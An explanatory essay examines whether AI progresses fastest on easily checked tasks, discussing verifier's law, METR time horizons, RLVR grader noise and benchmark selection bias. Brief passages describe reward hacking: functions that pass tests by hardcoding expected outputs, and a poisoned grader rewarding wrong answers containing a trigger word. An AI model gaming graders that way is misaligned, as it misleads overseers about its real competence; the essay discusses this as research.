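# Benchmark selection bias and the claim that AI improves fastest at easily checked tasks

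## The claim that easily checked tasks improve fastest, and how progress is measured

Verifiability is how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can judge the quality of a finished piece of work. A completed Sudoku grid is easy to check because anyone can go over the rows, columns and boxes in a minute or two. A plan for a new line of research is hard to check because its value may not be clear for years. Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) believe the verifiability thesis, the claim that AI systems improve faster at a task because it is easier to check.

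AI has gained a great deal in programming and mathematics, where a machine can often check the work. It is harder for a machine to check a choice of what to investigate next, or a good deal of other skilled work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the central question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work whose success is harder to measure. Anyone who expects AI systems to take over AI research soon needs some answer to that question.

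Most of the evidence that AI improves fastest at easily checked tasks comes from benchmarks, and researchers usually build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to check. The pattern might therefore partly reflect what researchers measure, what companies report and what developers train for.

### From attempt to score to reward

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The score often comes from an automated grader, a program that checks work without human judgment, for example by running a test suite or comparing answers with an answer key.

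A coding benchmark might ask for a function that removes repeated entries from a list and keeps the rest in their original order. Five tests each run the function on a list and compare the output with the right answer. For the list 3, 1, 3, 2, the function should return 3, 1, 2. An AI model might write a function that removes the repeats but also sorts what remains, so it returns 1, 2, 3. This function passes the two tests whose lists were already in ascending order and fails the other three. An attempt must pass all five tests to count, so this one scores 0. A function that copies each entry only the first time it appears passes every test and scores 1. If the benchmark has 200 such tasks and the model solves 140, its result is 70%.

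Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same kind of grader in training. Suppose the model writes eight attempts at the function and three pass. Those three get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0. The training algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the steps in the successful attempts more probable and the steps in the failures less so. *RLVE* (2025) gives an even simpler example, in which one program generates arrays of numbers for the model to sort and another scores the answers. Making the problems harder only requires longer arrays, and nobody has to read the model's work.

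Training on human ratings is messier because two people may rate the same answer differently. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats that disagreement as noise that carries over into any reward built on human preferences.

Automated graders can be wrong. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) defines the ideal grader as a procedure that always finishes and returns 1 if a solution is valid and 0 if it is not. Five tests don't meet that standard, because a function that merely contained the five expected outputs would score 1 and be useless on any other list. On Terminal-Bench, one of the benchmarks in *Veritas* (2026), the official graders erred more by accepting wrong solutions, whereas graders written by an AI system mainly erred by rejecting correct ones. *Veritas* also notes that most tasks from real-world use come with no grader.

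### Verifier's law

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, published by the AI researcher Jason Wei in July 2025, is the best-known statement of the thesis. It starts from the observation that some tasks take far longer to do than to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Some take longer to check than to do. Anyone can invent a diet in seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

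People can also make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. A mathematics problem becomes trivial to mark once somebody has written the answer key, and a programming problem once somebody has written good tests. So a task's verifiability depends partly on the task itself and partly on how much effort people have already put into grading it.

Wei's law has two parts. How easily developers can train AI to do a task is "proportional" to the task's verifiability, and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. "Proportional" is loose, since Wei offers no units for either quantity, but the post does break verifiability down into five properties:

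1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

The list function does well on agreement, speed and scale. Its noise depends on how thorough the five tests are. Its reward is pass-or-fail, which Wei thinks is tolerable because averaging the scores over many examples gives a continuous number. Wei explains the law by arguing that a neural network learns most when a task has these properties, because training can then make many small adjustments to the weights, each carrying a lot of information.

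Read strictly, the law is about how easy training is and what AI will eventually solve, while the verifiability thesis is about how fast AI improves. Inferring the thesis from the law requires assuming either that developers put similar effort into easily checked tasks and hard-to-check ones, or that any difference in effort results from how easy the tasks are to check.

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published a claim similar to the law, but his focuses on how far an AI system can practise a task. Practice needs an environment that is resettable (the system can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can reward each attempt).

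*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) builds on Karpathy's idea of verifiability, representing it as a number between 0 and 1 in a theory of how much human effort AI-assisted work still requires. In this theory, verifiability reduces that effort but does not eliminate it, because checking whether an output is correct does not reveal what the correct output is.

### Time horizon

Comparing how fast AI improves at different tasks requires a measure of improvement, and an ordinary benchmark score is a poor one over long periods. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described the usual pattern in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Models do very badly on a benchmark at first. Developers improve them, and scores climb until they reach 100%, or a lower ceiling set by errors in the benchmark. The benchmark is then "saturated" and can no longer distinguish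 a good system from a better one.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a yardstick that spans many sets of tasks. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which the system succeeds half the time. METR finds it in three steps. It pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a single very slow attempt does not dominate. It runs the AI system on the same tasks, which automated graders score. Then it fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped line, to the chance of success at each task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

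ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t

where t is the time the task takes people and p is the system's chance of success. The number α rises with the system's ability, and β is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When p is one half the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve's β were 0.69, a value chosen for simple arithmetic and not METR's estimate, each doubling of task length would halve the odds of success. GPT-5 would then have even odds on a task of 2 hours 17 minutes, odds of one to two (33%) on one twice as long, and odds of four to one (80%) on one a quarter as long (34 minutes).

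These figures are averages over tasks. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. When AI systems can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, so the figure doesn't mean that GPT-5 works alone for two hours.

Horizons have since grown a great deal. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The longest horizons are also the least certain. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of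 Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the suite had few very long tasks, and the time people would need for them was often only a guess.

### Level and rate

A level is how well a system does at one date, and a rate is how fast that changes between dates. For time horizons, the rate is usually expressed as a doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Faisal puts the recent doubling time at 3.6 months.

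The level of AI performance in a field is easy to confuse with its rate of improvement. If AI systems had a time horizon of four hours in programming and four minutes in another field, and both horizons doubled every seven months, the levels would differ sixtyfold but the rates would be the same. The weaker field would trail by about six doublings, or three and a half years. Someone who looked only at today's scores would correctly conclude that AI was good at programming and bad at the other field. That would not support the verifiability thesis, which requires the easily checked field to have a shorter doubling time.

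Doubling times are also less sensitive than the horizons themselves to a uniform error in the human times. If METR had overestimated every human time by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a bias that could alter the doubling time.

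The choice of tasks matters more. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. If a modest change of tasks within software can shift the results this much, comparisons between software and quite different work require caution.

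Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that calling progress fast or slow requires a measure on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of heat, and that no measure of AI capability has this property. Nguyen and Fithian found unequal steps in METR's data. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems, so a rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Two fields with equal doubling times could therefore be improving by quite different amounts if they are on different parts of the scale.

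### The trouble with the benchmark evidence

METR's original trend line is also limited here because every task behind it has a success criterion that a program can check. Rein said METR focused on software because the risks that worry it most depend on software skills, developers concentrate on that field, and software outputs are easier to verify than, say, creative fiction. These reasons are sensible, but the result is a very good record of progress on easily checked work and no equally good record for work that is harder to check.

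Wei's argument from benchmarks has the same problem. Wei finds the law easy to believe because most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and have so far been solved. But Wei also writes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have objective truth, fast and scalable checking, and low noise, and that benchmarks without these properties would struggle to become popular.

If that is right, the run of solved benchmarks is weak evidence for the law. Testing whether easy checking speeds progress requires comparing easily checked tasks with hard-to-check ones, which had little chance of becoming benchmarks. If AI systems improved at legal strategy and at choosing research projects half as fast as at programming, researchers would still build their benchmarks from programming problems and exam questions, because they can grade those, and AI systems would still solve one benchmark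 after another. The record Wei cites would look much the same if AI systems improved equally fast at all three, so it gives little help in deciding between the two possibilities. This is selection bias, an error that arises because the cases observed differ systematically from the cases a claim is about. Popularity is also only one of the conditions a task must meet to become a benchmark that people cite.

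The record gives some support to the other half of the law, that AI will solve any task that is solvable and easy to verify. If AI had made no progress on easily checked benchmarks for decades, that prediction would look bad. But the prediction covers only easily checked tasks, whereas the thesis is that AI improves faster on those tasks than on ones that are harder to check.

None of this makes the thesis false, and researchers explain the pattern in three ways. One view is that verifiability itself speeds progress, because easy and reliable checking lets a system practise a task far more and learn more from each attempt. Another is that the pattern comes partly from what people benchmark, report and train for. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring biases benchmarks towards clearly defined tasks and away from messier real work. A third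 is that progress on hard-to-check work is real but poorly recorded, because such work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", in the words of METR's Matt Putz, quoted by Faisal.

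## The view that verifiability itself speeds progress

People who take the causal view think a good check helps while a model trains, while its developers compare designs, and while the model works on a task. Training gets most of the attention. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes models that do impressive engineering but struggle with new research, and gives "the standard explanation" that RLVR favours tasks whose good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart.

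### Cheap and informative training

Developers can train a model on far more attempts when a program does the marking. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each of 100,000 tasks. If a test suite takes two seconds per attempt, the marking takes about 440 hours of computing, which 500 machines can finish in under an hour. If a specialist takes an hour per attempt, the marking takes 800,000 hours, or about 400 working years. A developer who has to rely on specialists will settle for far fewer attempts or a cruder reward. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* treats speed of iteration as critical, and as the reason that progress has been faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

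The marks also have to carry information. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, set out a common way to turn marks into training signals. The algorithm compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If three of eight attempts pass, as with the list function, m is 0.375 and s is about 0.48, so A is +1.29 for each pass and −0.77 for each failure. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

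A faulty grader weakens this signal. If it passes a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong answers and fails a fraction ρ⁻ of right ones, at random, then the average gap in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

J is the share of right answers a grader passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes, so a grader that passes 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. When J is zero, the reward is unrelated to the quality of the answer, and when J is negative, training makes the model worse.

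Researchers can test this part of the causal view by making the grader worse while keeping the tasks the same. In one study in the survey, they flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which lowers J to 0.2. A small Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. When they flipped 50%, which lowers J to zero, the model did not learn. A Llama model already collapsed at 30%. Another team corrected cases where an ordinary rule-based grader had rejected right answers, and the team's model improved from 51.8 to 54.5.

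Grader errors that a model can learn to exploit do far more damage. When researchers rigged a grader to reward wrong answers containing the trigger "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

The reliability of a check therefore affects what a model learns, and these experiments are the best causal evidence for the view. But the effect is far from proportional, since a model can learn despite a great deal of random error in the check and then fail completely because of one loophole. The experiments also vary only the check's reliability, on tasks that already have an answer key or a test suite. They don't show how much slower progress would be in a field where a specialist has to spend an hour grading each answer.

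### A score for choosing among designs

Developers have to decide which data to include, how long to train, and which tools and instructions to give the finished model. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says easy checking also helps with these decisions, because a company can use the score on an easily checked task as an "outer loop" measure of whether a change helped.

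The size of the benefit depends on how many tasks a developer can afford to grade. Suppose one training recipe produces a model that solves 63% of programming tasks, and another produces one that solves 60%. If the developer tests each model on 200 tasks, the worse recipe will score higher by chance about a quarter of the time. With 5,000 tasks, this will happen about once in a thousand comparisons. A company that makes hundreds of such choices will keep most of the small gains in a field with an automated grader, but miss many of them where it can pay for only 200 human judgments.

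Even a dependable score can mislead a developer who relies on it too much. *VeriHarness* (2026) cites work on automatically evolved harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools and instructions. In that work, the evolved harnesses often did no better than using the same budget for more attempts, and they overfitted when they were selected and evaluated on the same tasks.

Greenblatt does not measure how much this mechanism contributes, but it matters to the argument because it makes developers' interest in easily scored work part of the effect of verifiability. On this view, the extra effort companies put into programming is one of the ways easy checking speeds progress, even if a critic raises it as an objection.

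### Checking while working

The remaining mechanism operates after training, when an AI system can write tests for its program, run them, fix what fails and test again. Greenblatt thinks this loop is the core reason for AI's success on very large software tasks. It works best when good tests are easy to write and run, and when the system can improve the program a little at a time. Poor judgment and silly mistakes then do less harm, because the system has another chance to find them.

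A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake on 1% of the steps in a project, and any mistake it doesn't repair ruins the project. Without repairs, it has a 50% chance of getting through about 69 steps. If tests let it catch and repair 95% of its mistakes, only 0.05% of steps ruin the project, and it has a 50% chance of getting through about 1,390. The horizon is 20 times longer, even though the system makes mistakes at the same rate.

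Several studies support the idea that the check has to come from outside the model. *VeriHarness* cites findings that models cannot correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and that their self-checks mostly confirm what they have already done. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) distinguishes a model that criticises its work by rereading it from one that compares the work with a result obtained by execution or measurement. Rereading can improve the work only so far because, unlike running the program, it adds no information.

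Making more attempts does not remove the need for a reliable check. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) notes that repeated sampling raises the chance of producing a right answer much faster than it raises the chance of picking it out. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes more generally that extra computation helps only if the model produces useful candidates and the system can evaluate them reliably.

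An imperfect check gives a limited benefit. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (2026) added an AI verifier to a system that researches questions and let the system revise its answers over several rounds. Accuracy rose by more than 8% but peaked at around the fourth round. By then the verifier had found most of the errors it would find, and it still occasionally rejected correct answers.

These studies compare performance with and without a good check at one date, so they don't measure how fast performance improves. Greenblatt links checking to the rate of progress by arguing that error recovery makes each doubling of the time horizon easier than the last. In the invented example, raising the share of repaired mistakes from 95% to 97.5% doubles the horizon. Raising it to just 98.75% doubles the horizon again, and a system that repaired every mistake could go on indefinitely. If AI systems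 get steadily better at recovering from errors, their horizons should therefore grow faster and faster, and this acceleration should start sooner on work where errors are easy to spot. Greenblatt believes it has already begun on some software tasks.

### Greenblatt's factor of 20

The tasks are software projects that are easy and cheap to verify and need few ideas that aren't already on the internet. As of 1 March 2026, Greenblatt tentatively put the 50% time horizon of publicly available models on such projects between a month and several years. That was around 20 times the horizon on METR's task suite, though a factor well above 100 seemed plausible. Greenblatt had expected a factor of 4.

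METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours. Four times that is a little over one working week, and 20 times is six weeks. The horizon at 90% reliability is much shorter, and Greenblatt expected it to be closer to hours or days than to months even at the end of 2026. Kwa, in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, likewise warns that a 50% horizon of some number of hours doesn't mean every shorter task can be delegated.

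The estimate rests largely on Greenblatt's own trials. Greenblatt built a scaffold, a program that organises the work of many AI instances, and gave it two software projects that might each take people 3 to 30 years of work. After an hour or two of written guidance and some reminders to keep going, it completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was of low quality. Greenblatt also drew on a C compiler that Claude had written almost entirely by itself, some results in hacking, and unpublished results from METR and the research group Epoch AI. Greenblatt hasn't said what the two projects were, no one timed people on them, and they weren't a random sample. The factor of 20 is an experienced user's judgment, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

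The unpublished results were probably those of Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark in which an AI system must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The copy has to match the original's output exactly, including on tests the system never sees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. The model's best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks.

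The original programs are public, so their code may have been in the models' training data. But memorisation doesn't seem to explain most of the success, because the models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they did seem to have memorised.

MirrorCode also gives some idea of pace. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Opus 4.7 had solved 56% of the benchmark by June 2026. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes the developers' finding that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. There is no comparable series of scores for hard-to-check work.

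Greenblatt's factor of 20 has the same gap. Both sides of the comparison consist of work that a program can mark, since automated graders score METR's suite too, so the factor doesn't measure the difference between checkable and uncheckable work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggests that automatic scoring may lead people to overestimate how useful AI systems are in practice.

In Greenblatt's account, the tasks differ mainly in whether the AI system can check its own work as it goes and improve it in small steps. Greenblatt ranks tasks in three levels. Tasks at the top are ones the system can easily check while working. Tasks in the middle are ones developers can score for training and evaluation but the system can't easily check itself. Tasks at the bottom are harder for anyone to check. The gap between the top and the middle seems to Greenblatt much larger than the gap between the middle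 and the bottom. If so, the factor of 20 is mostly evidence for the effect of checking while working, and it has little bearing on how much RLVR or a dependable development score contributes.

The post's closest comparison with messier work shows a much smaller difference. Greenblatt thinks that horizons on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies are shorter than on METR's suite by a factor of 2 or 3, and that this gap isn't growing rapidly, so the doubling times must be similar. If the internal tasks are generally harder to check, his impression is some evidence against the verifiability thesis.

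Elsewhere in the post, Greenblatt claims that AI systems have poor taste and judgment in many fields, particularly those where reinforcement learning is harder, and that these are improving "substantially slower" than the systems' general ability to carry out tasks. One possible reason is that taste comes mostly from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, or from reinforcement learning in the same field. Greenblatt guesses that pretraining advances two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole. This account is almost exactly the verifiability thesis, but Greenblatt bases it on personal experience.

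Progress also depends on finding good ideas. Greenblatt also gave the scaffold a hard AI research problem that was easy and cheap to check. It made only between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly because it was bad at finding good ideas and choosing among them. People had already optimised what it was trying to improve, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, the work was easy to check in both cases, so ease of checking can't explain why the scaffold made months of progress in one and days in the other.

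### Easy to check or easy to divide?

One commenter offered a rival explanation for the long horizons, which is that many of these projects are easy to split up. An engineer who joins for a few days to help rebuild an existing program can pick one failing test, look at how the original behaves, write the missing piece, and run the other tests to check that nothing broke. The next engineer needs to know very little about what the last one did. The commenter proposed measuring a project's horizon by how long each engineer would have to stay if an unlimited supply of them worked on it in turn. By that standard, the projects that Greenblatt assigned a horizon of months or years might have a horizon of a few days or a week.

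On this account, a huge team working in this way would make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover and would leave code that was hard to maintain, which is roughly what the reader saw in the AI systems' work. The reader accepted that reinforcement learning played some part, but thought that ease of division was the dominant effect on the very longest tasks, and so expected less impressive results on projects that are hard to divide among many people.

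Greenblatt broadly agreed, and thought it reasonably likely that the horizon would be only a few days on the reader's definition. The scaffold mostly worked by dividing tasks. But Greenblatt had never meant to allow unlimited labour, only a budget between 1% and 100% of what people would cost. A short horizon on the reader's definition could also have large consequences, because an AI system that can replace a succession of people who each stay a week could speed up a lot of research. AI systems may become unusually good at such work, because they can quickly absorb a complicated situation if someone has written it down.

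The exchange complicates the causal view but doesn't refute it. Tests help to divide a project, because each failing test is a small job with a clear end, so part of the benefit of easy division may be a benefit of easy checking. But some tasks have only one of these properties. A long novel can be divided into chapters for translation, although the quality of the result is a matter of judgment. A short proof that depends on a single insight may be easy to check but impossible to divide. Rebuilding programs is easy both to check and to divide, so we can't tell from success at it which property was responsible.

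### Results that no benchmark asked for

AI systems now produce checked results that nobody set as a test, which is a good answer to the charge that the causal view's evidence comes from a biased set of benchmarks. The theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has left P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics. P versus NP asks, roughly, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In November 2026, AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations built from additions and multiplications.

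The proof concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. To compute it, pick one number from each row without using any column twice, multiply the picks together, and add up these products over every possible way of picking. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) dates the conjecture that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can do this to Leslie Valiant in 1979. Anthropic's paper shows that for a table with n rows the circuit must have a size of at least

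2^(c (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. Any polynomial n^k equals 2^(k log n), taking logarithms to base 2, and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k log n however large k is. The circuit therefore has to grow faster than any polynomial.

Valiant chose this problem decades before anyone could have picked it to make language models look good, and no proof existed for the models to memorise. AI has also made progress on matrix multiplication. The exponent for matrix multiplication describes how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, and the schoolbook method has an exponent of 3. According to Computational Complexity, Google DeepMind lowered the record to 2.37117 in August 2026 and OpenAI reached 2.25 in October. In November OpenAI proved that no method built from ordinary arithmetic can do better. These results show that AI's progress on checkable problems is not an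 artefact of benchmark design.

Checking is also as easy as the causal view requires. Both VP ≠ VNP proofs come with versions in Lean, a language in which a small program confirms that every step follows. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean certifies only the formal statement, so somebody still has to check that the statement means what it should. Reading a statement takes far less work than reading a proof, and the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines.

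But the thesis is that AI improves faster at easily checked tasks than at others, and these results show only that it performs very well at the easily checked ones. Even the rapid fall of the matrix exponent is not compared with AI's progress at tasks that are hard to check, such as planning clinical trials or judging which research programmes deserve money.

Success in such fields would also be much harder to notice. 张 (2026) reports in China's Science and Technology Daily (*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*) that Anthropic and OpenAI published their proofs about four hours apart, before any mathematician had gone through all of Anthropic's by hand. They could do so because Lean had already checked the work. If an AI system had chosen an excellent research programme that same day, its developer would have had nothing to announce for years. Looking beyond benchmarks removes one selection bias, but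 a list of famous AI achievements still favours work whose success is obvious.

Progress on a problem depends on much more than having a good way to check solutions, as P versus NP illustrates. A proof that P ≠ NP would be as suitable for checking in Lean as the proof of VP ≠ VNP, but Fortnow doesn't expect a person or a machine to find one in his lifetime.

The new proofs also complicate the claim that judgment lags behind. In April, Greenblatt found AI systems bad at coming up with ideas and at deciding which to pursue. By November, one had settled Valiant's conjecture with what Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher quoted by 张, considered a large advance on the techniques mathematicians had before. Lean can check a finished proof and each lemma along the way, but it can't score whether a half-formed approach is worth another week. Perhaps training on finished proofs taught the models to make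 that choice well, in which case verifiability also improves skills that can't be checked directly. Or perhaps AI systems have become better at this kind of judgment in general, and mathematics is where people can see the improvement.

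## The view that the pattern comes partly from what is benchmarked, reported and trained for

Benchmark scores, like lists of famous results, are a filtered record of what AI can do. A task adds to the evidence that AI is improving quickly only if someone can afford to build a benchmark from it, other researchers adopt the benchmark, developers report scores on it, and people keep using it until AI systems solve it. Being easy to check helps a task at each of these four steps, and the advantages multiply. If an easily checked task were twice as likely as a hard-to-check one to pass each step, it would be 16 times as likely to pass all four.

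People who suspect a bias can accept all of the causal view's claims about graders and training. They doubt only that those claims explain the whole pattern. Part of the pattern may come from which tasks are benchmarked and which results are reported, and some of the real difference may come from where developers put their effort.

### Building a benchmark

Grading can be a large part of the cost of running a benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks and an expert paid $100 an hour needs half an hour to grade each answer. Grading one model costs $50,000, and grading 20 models costs $1 million. With a test suite, the only grading cost is the computing needed to run it. Tom Adamczewski, a benchmark developer, said on Epoch AI's podcast that programs score basically all traditional benchmarks. Paying people to grade a thousand answers would not have been feasible.

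His colleague Greg Burnham added that benchmarks outside mathematics, science and coding have been rare. Within mathematics, too, benchmarks favor problems whose solutions can be easily checked. One of the group's benchmarks, FrontierMath: Open Problems, consists of unsolved problems for which each contributor writes a program that can verify a solution. This requirement excludes questions whose answer would be a fruitful new definition. Burnham finds that the bottleneck is thinking of interesting open problems that meet it.

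Terminal-Bench's contributors spent thousands of hours developing and reviewing hundreds of tasks, and they had little reason to spend that time on tasks they couldn't score. Bercovich (2026) draws on their experience in *Good Benchmarks* and writes that a good task must be verifiable, as well as correct, solvable, well specified and hard for interesting reasons.

The research literature is largely consistent with these incentives. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching, in which a program compares the answer with a stored one, for at least part of the scoring, and 40.7% used only exact matching. Human ratings were part of the scoring in 13.0% and the only method in 1.8%. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

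Benchmark builders also tend to use whatever tasks are available. In the same review, 12.3% of benchmarks relied entirely on data that was already available, and only 7.0% drew all their tasks at random from a defined range. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can handle larger numbers.

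Benchmarks for AI research also favor easily checked tasks. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the largest group grades systems on machine-learning engineering against an objective standard, such as a trained model's accuracy on data it hasn't seen. Benchmarks that test whether research is sound and reproducible remain a minority.

### How much human work benchmarks cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares AI benchmarks with the work people do. It covers 43 agent benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks, in which an AI system acts in an environment such as a web browser. A language model assigned a sample of the tasks to occupations and activities in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of jobs. On 90 examples that people also classified, its classifications matched theirs around 90% of the time. The paper then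 compares the results with employment and pay across 1,016 occupations.

Computing and mathematical jobs account for 7.6% of US employment but dominate the benchmarks. Management makes up 1.4% of the benchmark examples, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and legal work 0.3%. Among work activities, the benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which account for an estimated 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, and largely leave out dealing with other people.

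Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmark builders follow "methodological convenience" and favour fields with clear instructions and easily verifiable rewards. The neglected fields are mostly digital, so physical work doesn't explain the neglect. The team estimates that 88% of management work is digital, along with 71% of architecture and engineering and 70% of legal work. Benchmark builders also don't simply choose the most valuable fields, since management is among them when measured by total pay.

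That conclusion is plausible, but the team didn't rate the fields for verifiability, and other explanations fit the same figures. For example, people who build AI benchmarks usually know how to program, so they can write realistic programming tasks without hiring anyone. Engineering also fits the team's explanation poorly, because software can check many designs for strength or electrical faults, yet the field supplies less than 1% of the examples.

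Some benchmark builders have recently become more willing to pay for expert judgment. *JobBench* (2026) lists several workplace benchmarks that rely on it, including GDPval, where experts grade the work, and PRBench, which has expert-written rubrics for legal and financial reasoning. GDPval covers a wider range of work than any other benchmark in Wang and colleagues' collection, but it has only 220 of the collection's 72,342 tasks. These benchmarks are also too new to have a long record of progress.

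### Adoption

AI developers make little use of most new benchmarks. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. Even if all 190 were among the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, developers left the other 255 out of those reports.

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) described how benchmarks caught on before the chatbot era. A leaderboard and some early citations attracted submissions, which attracted more. Other benchmarks faded, sometimes because they were inconvenient or tedious to run. Automated grading therefore gives a benchmark an advantage, because researchers can quickly compare a new method with everyone else's. This is a good reason to expect easy checking to help adoption, but the paper gives no figure for how much.

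The name "lottery" refers to how a method's success depends on which tasks the field happens to have chosen. SuperGLUE, a popular benchmark at the time, averaged scores on eight language tasks. Dehghani and colleagues took about 55 models and recalculated the ranking for every choice of four of those tasks. Six different models came first in at least one of the 70 rankings, and nearly 60 of the 70 differed in their top three.

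A winning method then attracts more research and tuning, which improve it further, and nobody learns what the same effort would have achieved with another method. The same argument applies to kinds of task. If researchers settle on programming problems as their common test, they will discover methods that suit programming. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI systems may still be unable to keep learning over long periods partly because there is no strong benchmark for that ability. This is a conjecture, and the reverse could be true, since researchers may put off building a benchmark for something no system can do.

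### Reporting

When a model is easy to score, its developer can see a result before deciding whether to publish it. This happened on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

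Choosing the best score from several versions of a model raises the published figure even when the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to the Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of around 20 points, or a standard deviation of about 10. If 27 equally good versions had random errors of that size, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

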